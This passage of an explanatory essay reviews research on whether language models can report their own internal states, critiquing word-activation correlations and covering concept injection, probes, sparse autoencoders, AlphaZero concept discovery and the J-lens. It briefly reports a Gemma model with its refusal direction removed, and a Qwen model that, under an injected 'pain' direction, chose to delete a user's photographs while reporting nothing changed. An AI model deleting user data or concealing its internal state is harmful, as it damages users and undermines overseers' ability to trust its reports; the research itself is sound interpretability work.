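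As a control, the models wrote ordinary descriptions that called for the same words, such as essays on roller coasters for "loop", financial markets for "surge" and lakes for "mirror". The table shows the correlations between word counts and measures.

| Word group | Model | Measure | Self-examination (50 runs) | Ordinary description (25 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "loop" | Llama | Autocorrelation | 0.44 | 0.05 |
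| "surge" | Llama | Peak size | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| "mirror" | Qwen | Slow fluctuation | 0.62 | −0.09 |
| "expand" | Qwen | Slow fluctuation | 0.58 | −0.14 |
| "resonance" | Qwen | Peak size | 0.54 | 0.16 |

Dadfar accepts that "surge" is not specific to self-examination. Llama's activations peak higher when it writes about electrical surges than when it writes about crowds, so the word seems to go with intense subject matter of any kind. For the other four groups, Dadfar concludes that the words track Llama's processing only while it examines itself.

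### Is the difference real?

That conclusion requires the two correlations for each word to differ. Dadfar shows that the first is significantly above zero and the second isn't, which is a weaker result. A correlation can fail to reach significance just because there are too few runs.

The standard way to compare two correlations is Fisher's transformation. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ come from $n_1$ and $n_2$ independent runs, then

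$$z = \frac{\operatorname{artanh}(r_1) - \operatorname{artanh}(r_2)}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{n_1-3} + \dfrac{1}{n_2-3}}}.$$

The function artanh stretches the scale near 1 and −1 so that the uncertainty is about the same everywhere. A $z$ above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. For "loop",

$$z = \frac{0.472 - 0.050}{\sqrt{1/47 + 1/22}} = \frac{0.422}{0.258} \approx 1.6,$$

which isn't significant (p ≈ 0.10). "Resonance" also falls short, at 1.7. "Mirror" gives about 3.2 and "expand" about 3.1.

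Dadfar says that 25 descriptive runs are enough to detect a correlation of 0.53 or more 80% of the time, and that the observed 0.05 is far below this. But the control needed to detect 0.44, the correlation found in self-examination, and 25 runs would miss a true correlation of that size about 40% of the time. The 95% confidence interval around 0.05 is roughly −0.35 to 0.44, so the data barely exclude 0.44, if they exclude it at all. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the 25 runs produced essays on only five topics.

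The correlation for "expand" depends heavily on a few unusual runs. Without them it drops from 0.58 to 0.38, and $z$ drops to about 2.1 if the descriptive figure stays the same. The correlation for "mirror" drops only to 0.54, which still gives a $z$ of about 2.7. It also remains high, at 0.60, when Dadfar divides the slow fluctuation by the number of tokens, while the correlations for common words such as "the" fall below 0.13.

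"Mirror" is therefore the strongest statistical case, but it's hard to see what the correlation would mean. None of the words in the group ("mirror", "reflect" and "reflection") suggests that the size of the activations slowly rises and falls. "Loop" is a more natural match for autocorrelation, but Dadfar doesn't report a correlation between the two in Qwen, which also wrote "loop".

Dadfar says the pairs were chosen for their meaning and corrects for nine tests, but did not register the choices in advance. Five word groups and five measures in Llama would allow 25 pairs. Even if the word groups and measures were unrelated, 25 independent tests would produce at least one result as strong as the one for "loop" (p = 0.002) about one time in twenty.

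### Loops, length and repetition

Even a firm correlation with autocorrelation wouldn't show that the model's processing was looping. If the norms alternate between 2 and 3 for an entire run, they form a perfect loop, but their autocorrelation at a distance of one token is −1. If they instead drift slowly from 3 to 2 over the run, nothing repeats, but the autocorrelation is close to 1. Dadfar describes high autocorrelation as similarity between successive activations, but the measure uses only their norms, and two activations with the same norm can point in different directions.

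The text itself may explain the correlation. Some runs repeat one template, with a number, an invented label and a short definition each time, while others vary more. Repetitive text could lead the model to write "recursive" or "iteration" and also produce smoother activations. Those words could then describe the text the model has written rather than its internal processing.

*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) gives some support to the second half of this explanation. Cagnetta and Acevedo measured how similar a model's activations are at two positions in a text, and how quickly that similarity fades with distance. Much of the similarity came from features that stay active over a stretch of text, and removing those features reduced it. Their measure compares whole activations, so the finding doesn't directly apply to norms. But it suggests that a run with a constant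 topic and format will have more similar activations from one token to the next, whether or not the model is monitoring anything.

Dadfar's own control words support the same conclusion. The word "pull", which the prompt supplied as a label for each observation, correlated with autocorrelation at 0.40, almost as strongly as "loop" at 0.44. Dadfar replies that "pull" belongs to the method and tracks the output's dynamics by design, but "loop" could track them for the same reason. If a label that just marks another entry in the list correlates nearly as strongly, the correlation is little evidence that "loop" describes anything.

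Longer runs contain more of every word, and Dadfar deliberately did not adjust for length. Dadfar argues that a model that examines itself more deeply also writes more, so adjusting for length would remove part of the effect. This might justify saying that both kinds of word reflect deeper self-examination, but not that "loop" in particular tracks autocorrelation. For that, the count of "loop" would have to help predict autocorrelation even after accounting for length. In the steering experiments, Dadfar did count words per 1,000 characters.

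A small calculation shows how much an adjustment could matter. Let $x$ be the count of "loop" words, $y$ the autocorrelation and $k$ the count of "pull", as a rough stand-in for the number of observations. The correlation between $x$ and $y$ after adjusting for $k$ is

$$r_{xy\cdot k} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xk}\,r_{yk}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xk}^2)(1-r_{yk}^2)}}.$$

Dadfar reports $r_{xy} = 0.44$ and $r_{yk} = 0.40$ but not $r_{xk}$. If $r_{xk}$ were 0.5, the adjusted correlation would be 0.30, which is just significant with 50 runs, but if $r_{xk}$ were 0.7, it would be 0.24, which is not significant.

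On length, Dadfar mainly replies that the descriptive essays were much longer and contained about 39 "loop" words each, compared with 4.4 in self-examination, yet showed no correlation. But a correlation depends on differences between runs within a group. If all the essays were about equally long, length couldn't produce a correlation among them, however long they were. The number of "loop" words in an essay may also depend mostly on its topic, such as roller coasters or knitting.

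The prompt is another possible source of the vocabulary. It includes the phrase "something activates", and one of the sample runs begins, "Activation: A fleeting sense of self-awareness sparks." It also instructs the model to examine its handling of the same question a thousand times. "Loop", "recursive" and "iteration" accurately describe that task, so anyone reading the prompt could have supplied them.

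Dadfar's prompt does allow the model to report nothing, and some runs under the deflationary prompt ended with words like "nothing" and "absence". The forest prompt also produced none of the self-descriptive vocabulary. But these points don't settle whether the words came from the model's activations or from the task description.

### Steering with "glint"

Llama hardly ever wrote "shimmer" without steering. To get a steering direction, Dadfar had a smaller Llama write "glint" in two contexts and subtracted its average activations in one from those in the other. One prompt asked for a scene in which light glints off a lake. The other told the model to examine its own processing and "report any glints — moments of recognition or activation". The main prompt contains none of the words that Dadfar counted, but the prompt used to make the steering direction gave the smaller model a self-descriptive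 term and its definition.

The two sets of activations differed clearly, as one would expect for two senses of a word in texts on different subjects. The direction generalized to some extent, separating 20 new prompts about the model's inner workings from 20 about other things, with only one prompt in the overlap. Five random directions did not make the small Llama write in the same first-person, experiential style.

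Adding the direction to Llama 70B made it use more self-descriptive vocabulary. The pooled effect was $d = 0.59$, where $d$ is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. Changing the prompt from neutral to deflationary reduced this vocabulary by about twice as much ($d = -1.17$). Dadfar interprets this as a "permission gate": the model produces observations about itself, and the prompt determines how many appear in its output. A simpler explanation is that the model treats the prompt as an instruction about what kind of text to write. The deflationary prompt would reduce the vocabulary under either explanation, so the comparison can't distinguish between them.

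Among steered runs, those with more "shimmer" words also had more variable activation norms. Across 70 pairs of runs, one steered and one unsteered, the change in the word count correlated with the change in variability at 0.36. Dadfar says this "closes the causal loop", because steering raises the variability and the variability predicts the word.

But steering could cause both changes separately. The "shimmer" group includes "glimmer" and "flicker", which are close to synonyms of "glint", so a direction made from "glint" could easily produce them. It may also affect the norms directly. If $\hat d$ is the steering direction, with length 1, and $\alpha$ is the strength, then

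$$\lVert h_t + \alpha \hat d \rVert^2 = \lVert h_t \rVert^2 + 2\alpha\, h_t^\top \hat d + \alpha^2.$$

The steering vector was added at a strength of 2.5. In the unsteered essays about electrical surges, the largest norm at this layer averaged about 3.0, so the added vector was nearly as long as the largest activations. If the recorded norms include the added vector, they will vary more when some tokens' activations point along the "glint" direction and others don't, which is likely in a run that repeatedly mentions glimmers and flickers. A correlation could then appear even if the model detected no variability.

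To rule this out, researchers could use random directions that disturb the norms by the same amount. If the extra variability makes the model write "shimmer", these directions should produce the word too.

### Looking within a single run

All of these correlations compare whole runs, so they can't show whether "loop" appears at the moments when autocorrelation is high. Dadfar proposes a better test but leaves it for future work. It would check whether autocorrelation within a single run is higher around the places where the model writes "loop" than elsewhere.

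Researchers could compare the model's activations over the 100 tokens before each "loop" with those over other stretches from the same part of the run. They should exclude the word itself, because it might affect the activations, and match the stretches for how repetitive the text is. Comparing within a run would remove differences in overall length and style.

They could then give the model the same stretches again, introduced as another system's writing about a machine. If the activations were just as smooth, the text would be enough to explain the autocorrelation, with no reason to connect it to self-examination. If the smoothness disappeared, Dadfar's interpretation would be much more plausible.

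The study seems to have no independent replication or published critique yet. Dadfar has published the analysis files and a link to the code, so others could calculate the adjusted correlation for "loop" without any new runs.

### Ratings from 0 to 9

Nobody knows which measure "loop" should match. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) avoided this problem in *Don't Ask* by using states with ordinary names. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight open models. After each reply, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, then removed the question so that it couldn't affect the rest of the conversation.

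They compared the ratings with probes, which are directions in the activations that measure how strongly a state, such as happiness, is present. To make the happiness probe, they told a model to answer neutral questions as if it were happy and as if it were sad, and compared the two sets of activations. The probes worked reasonably well by other standards. Steering the model along them changed the tone of its replies in the expected direction, according to a separate AI judge.

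The model's ratings were only weakly related to the probe's reading during the reply before the question. Even in the cases with a clear positive association, this reading explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings. The reading at the token just before the model gave its number explained 13.6%. By then, the question had shifted the reading by about three standard deviations, and a question about the length of the reply shifted it just as much.

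So a model's answer may reflect a state that the question helped to create. The same problem applies to Dadfar's study, because the prompt that asks the model to observe its processing also determines much of that processing. Even if a word matched the activations perfectly, we might learn nothing from it about how the model works without such a prompt.

The ratings also weren't specific to the state being rated. For each of the 32 combinations of model and state, Martorell and Bianchi checked which of the four probes was most strongly connected with the rating. It was the matching probe in only nine, compared with an average of eight if probes were picked at random, although a finer measure showed a slight preference for the matching probe. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the happiness rating followed the interest probe (0.77) far more closely than the happiness probe (0.10).

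They were also not specific to the model. A model's ratings of itself were related to its ratings of the user almost as closely as to its ratings of "the assistant", which is another name for the model. For focus, they were related more closely to its ratings of the user. Specificity to the right probe did not improve with size between 1 and 27 billion parameters, though larger models distinguished themselves better from the user.

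Steering along a probe changed the matching rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations, so the ratings had some connection to what the probes measure. But a probe may measure the emotional tone of a text more than any state of the model, and none of the models was close to the current frontier.

The same specificity check would be useful for coined words. "Loop" should follow autocorrelation more closely than it follows the other measures, and more closely than "mirror" or "pull" does. Dadfar gives results for selected pairs and a set of control words, but not for every pairing of a self-descriptive word with a measure.

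### Planting a concept

Martorell and Bianchi learned the most from changing the activations themselves. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic built a whole test of self-report on this idea in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in October 2025. The method, called concept injection, works like this:

1. Record the model's activations for "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activations for the same request with other words. The result is a direction for bread, $v_c$.
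2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations, and that they will do so on some trials.
3. On those trials, add a multiple of $v_c$ at one layer. On the others, add nothing.
4. Ask, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?"

As in the test of "wait", the results include a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Here, the hit rate is the share of injection trials on which the model answers yes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other trials on which it does. Lindsey set a stricter standard for success. The model had to name the thought correctly, and it had to report noticing the thought before mentioning the word, since otherwise it could have worked out the answer by reading its own reply.

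At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 met this standard on about 20% of trials, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was clearly no. It still succeeded 18% of the time when the prompt also invited it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so its yes answers weren't just a way to bring up the injected concept.

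This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experimenter sets the cause and knows the right answer. In Dadfar's runs, a repetitive style could have produced both the word and the activations. In an injection experiment, the prompt is identical with and without the injection, so if the model answers yes more often after an injection, the injection must be responsible.

Lindsey's criteria for introspection help show what the "loop" result lacks. A report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report. Dadfar never changed the autocorrelation to see whether "loop" became more or less likely. The state must also influence the report through the model's internals, not through the text the model has already written, and a model can detect repetition in that text. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is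 in the state, which Lindsey admits his own experiments show only indirectly.

### What the replications found

Researchers have since repeated the test on open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two very large open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used 500 concepts and compared versions of Google's Gemma, including one from which the researchers had removed the direction that causes refusals.

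| Model | Hits | False alarms | Noticed and named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | up to 53.9% | 0 of 30 | up to 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | 0 of 50 | up to 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% | 4.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B without refusal direction | 63.8% | 7.3% | 24.1% |

The figures for Qwen and Llama come from the best layer for each measure and count only coherent replies. Thirty trials without a false alarm are also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10%.

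Gemma's base model answered yes on about 40% of trials whether or not there had been an injection, so it couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart. Olmo became able to do so when its training began to use comparisons of better and worse answers. Later training therefore affects both whether a model reports a state and which words it uses. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of detection in models' middle layers, but the signal weakened before it reached the output, so the models answered that they had noticed nothing.

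A model may say it detects an injection only because the injection makes it more likely to say yes to any question. In the small models tested in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), injections raised the probability of "yes" just as much for control questions, which fully explained the apparent detections. Lederman and Mahowald found a milder version of this in Qwen. At one setting where it detected injections well, it also reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked about the actual injection, so a general bias toward yes doesn't fully explain its detections.

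In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the yes-or-no question with a choice of locations. They injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens, or nowhere, and asked the model which one had changed. Three small models picked the right token 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The models correctly answered "none" on 63% to 89% of trials without an injection. Zou and colleagues used only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't work out the location by reading its own reply. Accuracy was below chance when they injected random directions of the same size, so the models weren't just responding to a large disturbance. However, the test used the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, and accuracy varied a lot with the labels.

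A model may notice a change without introspecting. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they didn't inject a concept but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with one. Llama 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought in these trials. When the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, manipulated activations and no manipulation, they couldn't reliably tell the first two apart, so they may only be detecting that something is odd.

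A model can also be in a state that affects its behaviour and never mention it. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, injected a direction that earlier researchers had identified with pain. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters did not name it in any of 2,880 trials, although a probe could distinguish the pain direction from sadness almost perfectly just before the model answered. When the model had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a lamp, it deleted the photographs at least 80% of the time under "pain" and at most 29% under "sadness".

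"Pain" may be the wrong label. When smaller models continued the phrase "I feel:" under this direction, they wrote words like "guilty" and "worthless" but none for physical pain. A wrong label can't be the whole explanation, because without special training the Qwen model always answered that nothing had changed. With training, the smaller models learned to report the state without error on new tasks, so the information was available to them.

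Ferrara's controls would improve any study of self-descriptive words. In one, the model sees only the text it wrote under the injection, with the injection switched off. If it gives the same report, the text alone was enough to produce it. Another control injects random directions that disturb the output as much as the real direction does.

### Naming a known concept

Concept injection can show that a model's report depends on its activations, but not that the model has invented a concept. Lindsey made the direction for "bread" from the English word, so the model already had both the concept and its name, and a correct answer only matches one to the other.

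Even this matching may be weaker evidence of recognition than it looks. Lederman and Mahowald found that detecting an injection and naming it are largely separate. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Its wrong answers weren't related to the right concept, as they should have been if it had partial access to the content. When the injection stopped before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often, but mentioned the right concept much less if the injection had been in the later layers. When later-layer injections continued into the reply, they were probably pushing the word into it without the model recognizing anything.

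A model can therefore detect a real change in its activations and then describe it with whatever word comes most easily, and a self-descriptive term could arise this way. In one of Lindsey's successful trials, the injected concept was poetry, and Claude wrote that meaning can "shift and shimmer between the lines". The detection and the word "poetry" pass his test, but he warns that further such details may be made up, and the experiment gives no reason to think that "shimmer" describes anything.

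To test for invention, researchers would have to inject activation directions that have no existing name. Lindsey tried random directions, which Claude noticed in only 9 of 100 trials, even at high strength. The words it offered for these and for reversed concept directions had no discernible pattern, and included "mirror", "home" and "Pennsylvania". A model with its own word for such a direction would use that word in separate conversations, use different words for other directions, and recognize the direction in a new context.

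## Looking inside a model for concepts that have no word

A model may also have a concept that it never names. Such a concept is hard to find because researchers can't search the text for it. They have to look in the activations for patterns that the model uses in its ordinary work, and then work out what those patterns stand for.

### Splitting activations into features

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It turns the $d$ activations at one position into a much longer list of scores, sets nearly all the scores to zero, and tries to rebuild the activations from the few that remain. In the common TopK version, which *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies to a network trained on brain recordings, only the $k$ largest scores survive:

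$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2.$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and training adjusts the two matrices $W$ and the offset $b$ to make the error $\mathcal{L}$ small. Each entry of $z$ is a latent. Each latent has its own direction in the activations, and researchers treat that direction as a feature. Another version replaces the fixed $k$ with a penalty $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$ added to the error, where $\lVert z\rVert_1$ is the sum of the scores. This penalty pushes most scores to zero.

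Under this objective, a direction gets a latent if it helps to rebuild the activations, whether or not it has a meaning. A concept that the model rarely uses may therefore not get one. The autoencoder may also split one unfamiliar concept among several latents that each look familiar.

Even so, the method can find groupings that nobody would have thought to look for. *Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse autoencoders to find unknown concepts, gives an example from a language model doing addition. One feature was active for sums of roughly 40 and roughly 50, another for the final digit 5, and together they produced the answer "95". English has no word for "a sum of about 40 and about 50", but the concept isn't alien to people, who can describe it in a short phrase and also round numbers when they estimate.

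### How features get their labels

An autoencoder can have hundreds of thousands of latents, so researchers usually get another language model to label them. They show the model passages in which a latent is active and ask for a short explanation. To score the explanation, they take other passages, mark some words that activate the latent and some that don't, and ask a model to tell them apart using the explanation.

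A latent's explanation has to use existing words, which can hide an unfamiliar concept. Suppose a latent is active whenever an argument relies on an assumption that it later drops. If the strongest examples come from court judgments, the label will probably be "legal reasoning", and anyone scanning the labels for new concepts will overlook it. If the examples come from many unrelated subjects, the explanation may score so badly that researchers dismiss the latent as noise.

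The same procedure can produce a tidy label where the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. The random versions can't have learned any concepts, yet for the largest model, the explanations for the random version scored about as well as those for the trained one. The gap was wider for the smallest models.

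This is probably because a random network still receives the same input every time a word occurs, so a latent can respond to "bank" and be given an accurate label such as "the word 'bank'". When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, the scores fell almost to chance.

What did differ between trained and random networks was how specific the latents were to particular words. If $p_i$ is the share of a latent's activity that falls on token $i$, its entropy is

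$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

which is 0 if the latent responds to a single token and 3 if it responds equally to eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in the later layers, where one would expect more abstract features. In the random ones it stayed low. But entropy was also high when every occurrence had a new random embedding, so high entropy doesn't prove that a latent is abstract.

This makes it hard to distinguish concepts that have no word from noise, because both would probably be active on many different tokens and have explanations that score badly.

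### Seeds and interventions

A latent that is only noise shouldn't come back when researchers retrain the autoencoder from another seed, which is a different set of random starting weights, but latents often fail this test. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on part of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features appeared across seeds. Autoencoders trained with the penalty were more stable than TopK ones. The researchers conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

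A latent that one autoencoder finds and another doesn't can still represent something real. Suppose a model represents a place on a map with two numbers. One autoencoder might describe the map with the directions north and east, and another with north-east and south-east. The closest match between these directions has a cosine similarity of only 0.71, so someone comparing single features would conclude that the autoencoders had found different things, although both describe the same map.

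In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that recurred across runs carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict text. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details, but they reflected small groups of dimensions that did recur. An odd feature from a single run is therefore a poor candidate for a new concept, unless features from other runs cover the same space.

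A stable feature may still not affect what the model does, so researchers also have to steer the model with it and check whether the behaviour changes as the label predicts. The prediction has to be specific, since steering with the "evil" direction that Qwen described as dread also produced answers that a judge rated as evil.

If a feature has no label, someone has to predict its value from examples. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing whether a person has learned a machine concept by having them predict its value for new inputs. The paper defines machine concepts broadly enough to include "neuron 1383 fires", but the test also suits stricter definitions. If people could predict a feature after seeing thirty examples but not after reading any short description, that feature would be a good candidate for a concept without a word.

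A feature for "dropped assumption" would still be only a candidate for a concept. *From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that the features researchers recover from language models fall far short of human concepts, which form hierarchies and combine to cover new cases. The feature would be more convincing if the model could also combine it with others, for instance to recognize an assumption that someone drops deliberately.

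### Structure that a prompt creates

A pattern in the activations can also come from the prompt. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" on a graph, for example a square grid. The researchers took a random walk on the grid and wrote down each word they passed, so each word in the sequence was a neighbour of the one before it. After Llama 3.1 8B had processed enough of the sequence, its activations for the words took on the arrangement of the grid.

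*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tracks this process with a quantity called Dirichlet energy. In its basic form, if $h_i$ is the model's average list of activations for word $i$, it is

$$E = \sum_{(i,j)} \lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2,$$

where the sum covers all pairs of neighbours on the graph. It falls as neighbours become more alike. Since it would also fall if the activations for all the words became identical, a second measure checks whether distances between the activations match distances on the graph.

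Nothing in Llama's pretraining puts apples next to sand in this way, and the prompt never mentions a grid. The model inferred the arrangement from the order of the words, but the researchers had chosen that order. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text might miss the arrangement and detect only a familiar feature for "apple".

The arrangement may not be a concept either. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* finds that models often can't flexibly use what they have learned this way. A pattern can be clear in the activations even when the model can't apply it to a new task.

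Researchers can check whether the prompt created a pattern by taking the context away:

1. Measure how well the activations for the words match the graph after the random walk.
2. Put the same words in a new conversation without the walk, and measure again.
3. Repeat the walk with the words in different places on the graph.

Since the weights stay fixed, anything that exists only because of the walk must disappear in the second step. If the activations follow the new graph in the third step, the walk is the cause.

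The same check would work for self-descriptive terms. If researchers found a feature that was active whenever Llama wrote "loop" in Dadfar's runs, they could look for it while the model solved geometry problems, with no mention of self-examination. If it also appeared there and affected the answers, Dadfar's prompt could not have created it. Its absence would be harder to interpret, because the prompt may have created the feature or the geometry problems may not have called for it. Researchers should therefore try several other tasks.

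### AlphaZero's concepts

The most complete search for a machine's own concepts is the AlphaZero study. Its journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and contains nothing irrelevant.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for a direction $v$ in the activations that separated them. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred and the rejected continuation, they looked for

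$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \;\text{ for all } t\le T.$$

Minimizing $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values in $v$, makes most of them zero, which keeps the concept simple. An all-zero $v$ would also satisfy these constraints, so in practice the search must exclude it, for example by requiring a minimum gap between the two sides. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

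To find concepts that AlphaZero learned late, researchers used positions where a stronger and a slightly weaker version of the program disagreed about the best move. They also looked for layers in which AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games did. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions and the human games 7,857, even though the positions in the human games were slightly more varied.

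Next they checked whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

Students that trained on these positions improved more than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they also improved more on random test positions. So the chosen positions may have been better training material in general, and only part of the improvement may come from the concept.

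The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues took the $k$ main directions in the activations for human games, $u_i^h$, and for AlphaZero's games, $u_i^a$, and compared how well each set could rebuild $v$:

$$N_k(v) = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^h\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^a\Big\rVert^2.$$

A positive score means AlphaZero's games do it better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both filters.

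The filter counts a direction as "novel" if it is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of grandmasters' games, so someone may already have had the idea. The comparison may also have favored AlphaZero's own directions, because the concepts came from its games.

Finally, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles based on the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

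| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. If each concept counts once, these results, with a net gain of 11 puzzles, must have a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence is much weaker than the reported error implies.

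The study also had no human control group. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level are less susceptible to it. Giving other grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have tested this.

One of the concepts shows that a plan can be new to an expert who has words for all its parts. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further, so that Black attacks it with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the weakness, White would be losing. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles based on this concept, and two of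 four after studying AlphaZero's solutions.

Schut and colleagues note that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing concepts, because the words already refer to those concepts. They also admit that it isn't obvious what this position has in common with another that illustrates the same concept. So the direction may combine several ideas, or it may be one idea that people find hard to see. In an experiment in an earlier version of their paper, strengthening a concept's direction improved AlphaZero's play on that concept's puzzles, which makes it more likely that AlphaZero uses such directions.

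A system that learns without people can still develop some of the same concepts people use. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations.

### From chess to language models

Much of this method would carry over to a language model. Researchers could compare successful and failed attempts at a maths problem, instead of chess continuations, and look for directions that separate them. An earlier checkpoint of an open model such as Olmo 3 could be the student. People could then study examples and try to apply the concept to new problems, as the grandmasters did.

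The novelty filter is the main obstacle to using this method on language models. AlphaZero didn't train on human games, so they provide an independent standard, but a language model learns from human text. If a direction is missing from a sample of that text, the sample may be too small, since the training data cover far more than any person could check. Researchers could instead compare human solutions with solutions that a model found during RL, but the differences would include habits like writing "wait" as well as any new concepts. Chess, maths and programming also have a clear standard of success, but a model's descriptions of its own processing don't.

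Chess transformers are closer to language models in design. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied one with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65%. They describe the deeper representations as "alien". However, accuracy could also drop because the model has already used the information and no longer needs it, so the drop alone doesn't show that the deeper layers contain unfamiliar concepts.

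Nobody seems to have carried out the whole AlphaZero procedure on a language model. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) treats it as an open question whether such models can form new abstractions rather than just recombine existing ones. It cites an experiment in which GPT-2, trained on language, didn't come up with the abstraction of zero but learned it quickly from a few examples. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by today's standards, so its failure is weak evidence about current models. Their success at new problems doesn't settle the question either, because they may be solving those problems with existing abstractions.

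### The J-lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method that starts from words. For each token in a model's vocabulary, the J-lens finds the direction in the activations that tends to make the model write that token, immediately or later.

Suppose someone slightly changes the activations $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and affects the final activations at that position and every later one, $t'$. A table of these effects is called a Jacobian. The researchers averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

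$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

"Norm" rescales the numbers, the matrix $W_U$ gives every token a score, as it does at the end of the model's normal calculation, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens, which Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI*, compares to words on the tip of the model's tongue. Averaging over many prompts picks out what the activations generally make the model likely to say, rather than what it says in one particular text.

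In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top tokens changed from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones. None of these words appeared in the copied sentence.

The lens also passes an intervention test. When the model had silently chosen a sport, the lens ranked "Soccer" high just before the model answered. The researchers swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", and the model said "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

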